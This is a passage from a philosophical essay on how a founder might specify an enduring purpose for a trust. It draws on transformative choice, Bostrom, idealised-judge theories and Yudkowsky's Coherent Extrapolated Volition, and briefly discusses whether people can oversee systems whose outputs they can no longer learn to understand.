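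V = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future).

Suppose the founder is thinking of giving up the marsh to run a school for the rest of her life, which would turn her into somebody who loves schools. These are the values that each self would give to each plan:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self under that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the school | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Stay with the marsh | 6 | 6 | 6 |

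If the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the school scores 4.2 and the marsh scores 6. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the school scores 6.7 and the marsh still scores 6.

Pettigrew's approach improves on trusting only the self who is choosing, and it can explain why somebody might keep a promise that mattered to her twenty years ago. But the decision here depends on the weights, and her present self has to choose them. The scores also have to be on a common scale, so that a 10 from the future lover of schools means as much as a 10 from the woman who loves marshes.

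The method works best for changes that many people have gone through. Parents can tell a childless person how their values changed, and she can base her probabilities on that. If the founder's trustees could give themselves a new sense, or merge their minds with an octopus's, nobody could tell them what their future selves would value. They could put a catch-all in the last column of the table, but they would again have no basis for scoring it.

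### Big decisions and gradual ones

In a 2006 essay on big decisions, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described choices that change the chooser's deepest beliefs and desires. She called making such a choice *opting* when it is also irrevocable and the person makes it knowingly and remains troubled by the alternative she rejected. She distinguished the Old Person who makes the choice from the New Person who lives with it. Her example is a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He eventually had a child and became boring, but he was happy.

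The Old Person would see this as the outcome he feared, while the New Person thinks it turned out well. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the ordinary standards of rational choice can resolve this disagreement, because each person is internally consistent. The New Person's happiness shows that the man was wrong if he expected to be miserable, but not that he was wrong to dislike the kind of person he would become.

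Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks the difficulty comes partly from looking for a single moment of decision. People usually acquire new values through years of work. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what makes the music valuable, so she can't be acting on a full understanding of its value. But she isn't taking the class only for a good grade, and she would think something had gone wrong if that were all she got.

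Callard says that such a student acts on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she has yet to acquire. Part of this reason is something she can grasp now, such as her admiration for a teacher or the chocolate she promises herself if she stays awake through a symphony. The other part is the value of the music, which she knows she only partly grasps. She treats her present reasons as inadequate and expects to replace them. An ambitious person, such as someone who wants to be rich, may work just as hard but already understands what she is after.

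Callard's account shows that a person's reasons for a goal can reach somewhat beyond her present understanding. It answers Meno's paradox for values much as partial knowledge answers it for facts. But the student has a teacher who already loves the music and can correct her when she admires the wrong thing. Someone who joins a cruel gang may also feel that he doesn't yet appreciate its way of life, and find mentors eager to teach him. His sense that there is more to learn doesn't show that what he will learn is good.

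Aspiring to a value that nobody has yet is harder still, because there is no teacher. It must be possible, since no one loved symphonies before there was any music. People presumably came to love them by small steps, each of which they could partly appreciate from the one before. The founder's trustees could explore in the same way, by trying a slightly unfamiliar form of life and checking whether they find value in it before going further. However, a board that approves of each step may still arrive at something the founder would have hated. If it keeps records of what earlier boards thought, it can at least notice how far its views have moved.

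### Values that may already be ours

Bostrom makes a more ambitious argument in his essay *Transhumanist Values*. Transhumanists hold that people should be able to use technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bostrom argues that the ways of living, feeling and thinking open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is physically possible. We may be no better able to imagine the rest than chimpanzees are to imagine philosophy. Some of it may be extremely valuable, and he treats exploring it as the core transhumanist value.

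A person who accepts this may not have to abandon her present values for ones she doesn't understand. Bostrom explains why using a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom summarizes it, something is a value for you if and only if you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. Playing the cello may therefore already be a value for a man who doesn't want to learn it, or even want to want to. Bostrom suggests that our existing dispositions may similarly make some posthuman ways of living values for us now, even though we lack the intelligence or the senses to appreciate those ways of living. If so, people who explore them would be pursuing their present values.

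This improves on the founder's hope that a broad clause would be enough, because it explains how a value can be hers even if she has never thought of it. But Bostrom's premises show only that there may be such values. It is just as possible that some unfamiliar ways of living are worse than anything people have imagined, and that people perfectly acquainted with them would want above all to avoid them. Whether to explore depends on how likely each possibility is, how bad the worst discoveries would be, and whether the explorers could turn back. Bostrom recognises the danger and makes global security a condition of the project. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, goes further and rejects Bostrom's case that posthumanity would be better than present humanity.

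### A good that no human could be disposed to value

Suppose a creature made of thousands of parts drifts in the deep sea, and its life goes well when a certain pattern of pulses, the hum, passes between them. If no human would want to want the hum, however well she understood it and however clearly she thought, then on Lewis's theory the hum is not a value for humans. It can still be a value for the creature, because the theory makes a being's values depend on its own dispositions. But Bostrom's argument gives humans no reason to seek the hum, because the argument appeals only to what their own dispositions would lead them to want.

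A transhumanist could reply that people aren't perfectly acquainted with the hum until they have the senses to perceive it and a brain that can process it. Perhaps someone with those additions would want it. Lewis wrote of the fullest possible *imaginative* acquaintance, which leaves room for dispute about how much a person may change in the process. A rubber ball frozen in liquid nitrogen shatters, but this doesn't show that it was fragile at room temperature. If engineers have to rebuild a woman's brain before she wants the hum, her new desire may likewise be evidence about the rebuilt brain but not about her present values.

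Some additions do seem to reveal a disposition that was there before. If a blind man gains his sight and loves the colour of the sea, it is natural to say he was always disposed to love it. There may be no sharp line between his case and the rebuilt woman's. But if any change were allowed, almost anything would be a value for everyone, including Māra's wish to keep all beings from awakening, because engineers could presumably build a brain that wanted to want it. So Bostrom's argument needs some limit on how much a person can change, and there could be goods beyond any such limit.

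The founder could still care about the creature and want it to have whatever is good for it, as the Bodhisattva vow requires, without wanting the hum for herself or seeing anything in it. If she would still want to want this once she understood the creature fully, its welfare is a value for her on Lewis's theory, even though the hum is not. Her goal can then include a good that she could never appreciate. She would include it because she cares about the creature, so someone without that concern would have no reason to include it, however many new ways of living they explored.

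Suppose, finally, that people who fully understood the creature would stop caring about it. Lewis's theory would then imply that its welfare was not a value for them. Anyone who thinks its welfare would still matter has to reject the theory and hold that some things are good regardless of what humans are disposed to want. That view is respectable, but people who hold it can't use Lewis's theory to show that such goods are already among their values. They need another reason to think these goods exist, and some way to find out what they are.

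## Leaving the judgement to someone who understands more

If the founder can't find out for herself which unfamiliar goods exist, she could tell her trustees to do whatever a better judge would approve. She would then have to describe the judge but not the goods. An *idealised judge* is a better-informed or wiser version of a person or group, whose verdict people treat as authoritative.

### Three ways to improve a judge

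The philosopher Peter Railton used an idealised judge in 1986 to define what is good for a person, apart from morality. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his definition. We give an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination. We also give him full information about his body, mind, abilities, circumstances and history, including the laws of nature that govern them, and we remove any defect in how he chooses means to his ends. What is good for A is what this idealised version of him, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

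That last step matters because A+ may have no use for things that A needs. A fully informed founder wouldn't want to hire an ecologist, since she would already know whatever an ecologist could tell her. It doesn't follow that the actual founder should do without one. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal of this type for a very powerful artificial intelligence. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, while his *volition* is box B. The proposal is to act on humanity's volition, worked out under four improvements:

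- If people *knew more*, they would lose false beliefs like Fred's.
- If they *thought faster*, they would see better ways to get what they want. Yudkowsky includes thinking more intelligently here.
- If they *were more the people they wished they were*, their motives would meet their own standards. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
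- If they *had grown up farther together*, they would have influenced one another through more years of shared life and argument.

The machine would act only where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. It would weigh how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. People's wishes about the procedure count too, so the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

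In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *indirect normativity* for the strategy of specifying a process for finding a standard instead of the standard itself. Yudkowsky's proposal is one example. Another is to tell a machine to do whatever is morally right and rely on its greater intelligence to work out what that is. The second idealises only the reasoner's ability to discover moral truths and gives no special role to anyone's improved wishes.

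The versions can conflict. Suppose the founder enjoys breeding clever rats and doesn't mind that they suffer. Railton's procedure would give her a vivid understanding of their suffering, and she might still not mind. Yudkowsky's would also take into account whether she wishes she were kinder. An instruction to do what is right would rule out the breeding if it is wrong, whatever she wishes. But if there are no moral truths, that instruction would give the trustees nothing to follow.

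### Why an improved judge should have authority

In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that a person's desires make things good for her should prefer her improved desires to her actual ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises his argument. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and there would be no reason to replace it. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they help her detect what is good. If her desires make things good, Enoch said, improving them looks like a way to get the answers the theorist already wanted.

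Sobel replies that the improvement gives the person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. Somebody who wants to know which ice cream she likes best will first rinse the taste of toothpaste out of her mouth so that she can taste the ice cream as it is. She can do this without believing that one flavour is best independently of her liking it. Likewise, a desire based on a false picture of a marriage is in a sense not a desire for that marriage, so someone who holds a theory based on desire has a reason within that theory to prefer informed desires.

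This answer works for ice cream and for much of a person's own life, but it supports only some of the improvements. It explains why the judge needs information and imagination, but not why she should become more like the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky can justify that separately by appealing to Fred's own wish to be better. Sobel's argument is also about what is good for the person who has the desires, whereas the founder wants to know what is worth promoting in the lives of salmon and octopuses.

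If some purposes are worth adopting whatever anybody wants, Enoch's objection doesn't apply to the person setting the goal. She can use the judge to learn which purposes those are, as she would use a watch to tell the time, so she has an obvious reason to want a reliable judge. But then she has to find out whether the judge is reliable.

### Whether one mind could judge every life

To compare two lives fairly, an idealised judge seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could know this for every life. In one of his examples, a judge comparing all the first kisses a person might have couldn't experience them one after another, because only one would be first.

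Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article. A person can compare liquorice ice cream with peach by trying one after the other, because eating the first doesn't change her tastes much. But a life of sympathetic attention to others requires a different kind of person from a life of resolute obtuseness. Rosati argued that a judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely that no independent personality would remain to prefer one to the other.

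Norlin replies that she shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. A defender could also suggest that the judge live each life in turn and forget it before the next, so that each first kiss would seem like the first. But the judge must eventually compare the lives. If all the memories return at once, the same problem arises. If the judge relies on scores recorded at the end of each life, those scores need a common scale, as do the scores Pettigrew's past and future selves would give.

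Perhaps the judge doesn't need to be perfect. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists may rely on specific versions of these theories. It answers the objection that reconstructing people's preferences is not feasible, but grants that serious practical and conceptual difficulties remain. A judge who had lived in only two cities might still compare them better than the founder could. Comparing the lives of an octopus and a heron is harder, since no one has a standpoint from which to begin.

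### A judge who is a stranger

Rosati's other objection is that the improved person might care about different things. To understand how much a woman hurts her friends by listing their faults, her idealised self must be able to empathise with them. If the woman has no empathy, her idealised self's advice may not matter to her. In the same way, a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it.

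Railton's wording helps with the pie example, because the chocolate lover has to say what he would want the chocolate hater to want. It helps less with the example of the friends, because the two women disagree about whether the friends' feelings matter at all.

Norlin replies that the judge could know everything the actual person is *capable* of knowing, rather than everything. Such a judge would be less of a stranger to her but would share more of her limits. Rosati complains that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so neglect her ideals. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, by Beaulieu, answers by treating her ideals as part of her motives. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, advice to be kind comes from something in her, but without that wish this reply gives her no reason to listen.

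In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) finds a limit in Railton's account. My fully informed self can't want me to want something I would be irrational to want, so there must be a rational way for me to acquire the desire. What that self could reasonably want me to want therefore depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. If nothing the founder's fully informed self told her could give her a reason to want the hum, it couldn't reasonably want her to want it. Her limited understanding would then limit what even a fully informed judge could advise.

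The founder could try asking each creature's own idealised self what is good for that creature. But an octopus with full knowledge of physics and its own nervous system would differ from an ordinary octopus far more than Railton's A+ differs from A. A comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's objection, suggests replacing the imagined advisers with an investigation into what causes informed people's desires, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. Investigators could then judge directly by those causes. This plan is sensible for humans, whose desires we know fairly well, but the trustees would first have to find the causes of octopuses' desires.

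### The regress

Even if a perfect judge existed, the founder would have to choose that judge, or a procedure for improving one, using her present understanding. If she thinks wisdom consists in knowing theology, she will appoint a theologian. She could ask a wiser person to make the appointment, but then she would have to choose that person. Someone deciding how long to think can escape a similar regress by stopping, but if the founder stops, she still has a judge that her own judgement led to.

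Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers would choose the starting point. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he writes. But he argues that the first procedure only needs to be good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer. It can then replace itself with that one, so its designers don't have to get everything right the first time.

Whether this helps depends on how much the first judge influences later ones. Suppose each board of trustees appoints the next, and we look only at the weight, from 0 to 1, that a board gives to wild things as opposed to learning. In one case, each board's weight is halfway between its predecessor's and 0.7. If the founder starts badly at 0.1, the next three boards reach 0.4, 0.55 and 0.625. After ten appointments the weight is within 0.001 of 0.7, so her mistake has almost no remaining effect.

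In another case, each board leans twice as far from an even balance as the one before. A first board at 0.51 leads to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82 and then 1, while a first board at 0.49 eventually leads to 0. Whether the boards end at 1 or 0 therefore depends on a difference too small for the founder to notice.

Yudkowsky allows for both patterns. Different starting points might lead to the same final procedure, or to several that each look best by their own standard. He is content with the second result as long as people end up somewhere nice to live, but the competing procedures might not agree on what counts as nice. Agreement wouldn't prove that the judges were right, because every board in the first case might prefer 0.7 for the same mistaken reason.

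### Picking a good doctor

A more promising reply to the regress is that choosing an expert takes much less knowledge than being one. A patient who knows no anatomy can still choose a good doctor by finding out how earlier patients fared.

Suppose a good doctor correctly predicts the result of a treatment nine times in ten, and a quack five times in ten. A patient thinks a certain doctor is equally likely to be either. She then checks ten of the doctor's predictions and finds that nine were correct. The chance of getting exactly nine right is about 0.387 for a good doctor and 0.0098 for a quack. She can therefore be about 97.5% confident that the doctor is good, despite having learnt almost no medicine.

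Now suppose the founder is considering two judges. Both are right nine times in ten on questions she can check, such as how many frogs a pond will support. On questions she can't check, such as whether the hum matters, one is still right nine times in ten and the other only half the time. Both are equally likely to produce any given record on the questions she can check, so she can't use their records to tell which is which, however long those records are.

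The reply therefore depends on whether skill at checkable questions carries over to questions that can't be checked. It probably does to some extent, since a judge who reasons carefully and admits mistakes about frogs may do so elsewhere. The founder can also look at old predictions that couldn't be checked at the time but can be now. If the people who were reliable on the checkable questions of their day were usually right about these predictions too, she has some evidence that skill carries over.

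That evidence concerns facts, though. A patient knows before she meets any doctor that she wants to recover, and she can usually tell whether she has. Nothing comparable shows that a final end is the right one. The founder could test candidates by asking whether cleverer rats that suffer more would be an improvement, but she would be grading their answers by her own conviction. The test would exclude some terrible judges, along with any who rightly disagreed with her.

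Yudkowsky's general rule is not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. The founder can follow this rule when she chooses an ecologist. To follow it when she chooses a judge of ends, she would need to recognise better judgements about ends.

He also suggests a way to make the choice depend less on one's own mistakes. He imagines terrorists who are writing a powerful artificial intelligence and sincerely don't want to ruin the future. They would never adopt his values, so he has to find advice general enough to help people who are deeply wrong, and then follow it himself. The founder could similarly imagine a rival who wants to endow golf courses for ever. She might advise him to learn more, consult people unlike himself, and leave room for correction, and she should then do the same.

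This is good advice, and it doesn't assume that marshes are better than golf courses. But it is least reliable for mistakes that both founders make. If neither has wondered whether insects feel pain, neither may think to advise the other to consult someone who has.

### Verdicts the founder can't follow

Suppose the judge she has chosen reaches a verdict. Yudkowsky uses *distance* to describe how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the verdict seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would not be able to understand it at all.

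Yudkowsky suggests treating distant verdicts differently depending on whether they permit or forbid something. If people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for no reason anyone can understand now, that may not be a reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the existing cheesecakes. He wasn't sure whether this rule belonged in the first procedure or should come later.

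The founder's trustees could use the same rule. If they couldn't see the reason for the judge's instruction, they could still obey an order to spare a certain pond, since they would lose little, but refuse an order to flood the whole estate. However, some prohibitions do as much harm as commands. If the judge forbade the trustees to treat the frogs' fungal disease, obeying would leave the frogs to die.

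Another safeguard is to let somebody inspect the results before they become irrevocable. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the expected outcome and answer only yes or no. But he is sure that something in a good future would horrify us, just as much of the year 2000 would have horrified an American from 1800. Even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The Last Judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Still, if the founder ignored all horror, she would lose one of the few warnings she could recognise.

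### When an observer can no longer learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build the need for an observer into the definition of open-endedness. A system produces a series of *artifacts*, which could be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in her prediction of artifact T after she has seen the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

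- *Novelty*: however much she has seen, and whichever later artifact she considers, a still later one is harder to predict. For every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability*: seeing more artifacts always makes a future one easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E is the average over any randomness in the system. A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because once an observer has learnt how the noise is distributed, there is nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

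Different observers can reach different verdicts on the same system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but couldn't learn from them. An engineering student would find them new and could learn from them. A superintelligent alien would understand them but find nothing new. The observer also chooses how to measure error, and so decides which features of an artifact are interesting.

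Suppose an observer's error is T − t, which is how far ahead she is predicting. This meets both conditions. Now suppose she can't learn anything after the fiftieth artifact. Her error on artifact 80 falls to 30 by then and stays there as she sees more. Learnability fails, so the system is no longer open-ended for her, even though it produces artifacts exactly as before.

Hughes and colleagues accept this result. At some point, an average player of the board game Go can no longer learn to understand how the program AlphaZero plays, while an expert can follow it for longer. They think superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. They also argue that people can't give informed guidance to a system they no longer understand, so designers should aim for systems that explain themselves or teach their observers.

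This seems right as a guide to oversight, but it differs from the founder's goal. If a lineage of octopuses kept developing abilities that no zoologist could follow, the process would stop being open-ended for zoologists, but it would still be increasing capability under her clause. To keep the process open-ended for human observers, a trust would have to slow the octopuses' development, improve the zoologists' understanding, or find another observer.

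Hughes and colleagues allow other observers, including the system itself. An artificial intelligence with a larger memory than ours might find its own work open-ended long after we could no longer follow it. The founder would then have to trust its report. Hughes and colleagues also consider observers whose predictions approach *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction, and suggest that all such observers would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. That would make the verdict less subjective, but it wouldn't help a founder who could never make such predictions herself.

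The definition also doesn't require the artifacts to be good for anyone. A tapeworm could qualify if it kept finding new hosts in ways that surprised biologists but made sense once they had studied its history. Hughes and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that a system might fill its output with obscure theorems or useless proteins. They regard steering a system towards useful results while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

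### Three charters

The founder could fix a definition of her purpose for ever, name a judge, or give her trustees the power to amend the purpose.

A fixed definition, such as the dry weight of living matter on the estate, mainly loosens the limits of recognition and comparison, because a surveyor could measure that weight. But it would also make any mistake in the wording permanent. Nothing the definition omitted would count, so the trustees could comply by planting bamboo. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to giving a machine a short list of moral principles. If people care about 245 things and the machine pursues only ten of them, it may sacrifice all the others.

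If she named a judge, the purpose could cover things she had never thought about, which would loosen the limit of content. The judge could be a real person, such as the senior zoologist at the nearest university. But a zoologist can take bribes or make mistakes, and the university might later give the post to someone with very narrow interests.

An idealised judge is hypothetical, so no one can bribe it or consult it. Kawall (2006) argues in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that we often know how an ideal observer would react, and that other moral theories face many of the same difficulties about knowledge. The first claim is plausible in easy cases, such as whether to poison the river for fun. In hard cases, the trustees would have to guess, and a trustee who wanted a golf course could claim that the ideal judge would want one too.

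A power of amendment loosens the limit of choice, because later trustees who find that the founder had bad reasons for her purpose can adopt a better one. They can also adopt a worse one. Suppose each board lasts 25 years and has a 5% chance of replacing the purpose with one that the founder would reject even if she understood as much as the board, and that no later board reverses such a change. The chance that none of sixteen boards makes such a change over 400 years is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

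She could require two boards in a row to approve any amendment. If the second board judged independently of the first and also had a 5% chance of approving a bad change, the chance of avoiding one would rise to about 96%. But each board appoints the next, so the second may simply agree with the first. The rule would then do little except delay amendments, including good ones.

A founder who can't decide between the charters has some reason to start by giving the trustees the power to make amendments. They can later adopt a fixed definition or appoint a judge, but trustees bound by a fixed definition can't give themselves the power to change it. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for not building irreversible steps into the first procedure. The founder could also let an outside judge veto amendments but not propose them, which would be safer than letting a judge nobody understands give orders.

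If a founder lets trustees amend every term of a trust, they can also abolish the power of amendment and bind later boards to a fixed purpose, such as running a golf course. To prevent this, she would have to bar them from abolishing that power, and she could judge whether that was wise only by her present understanding.
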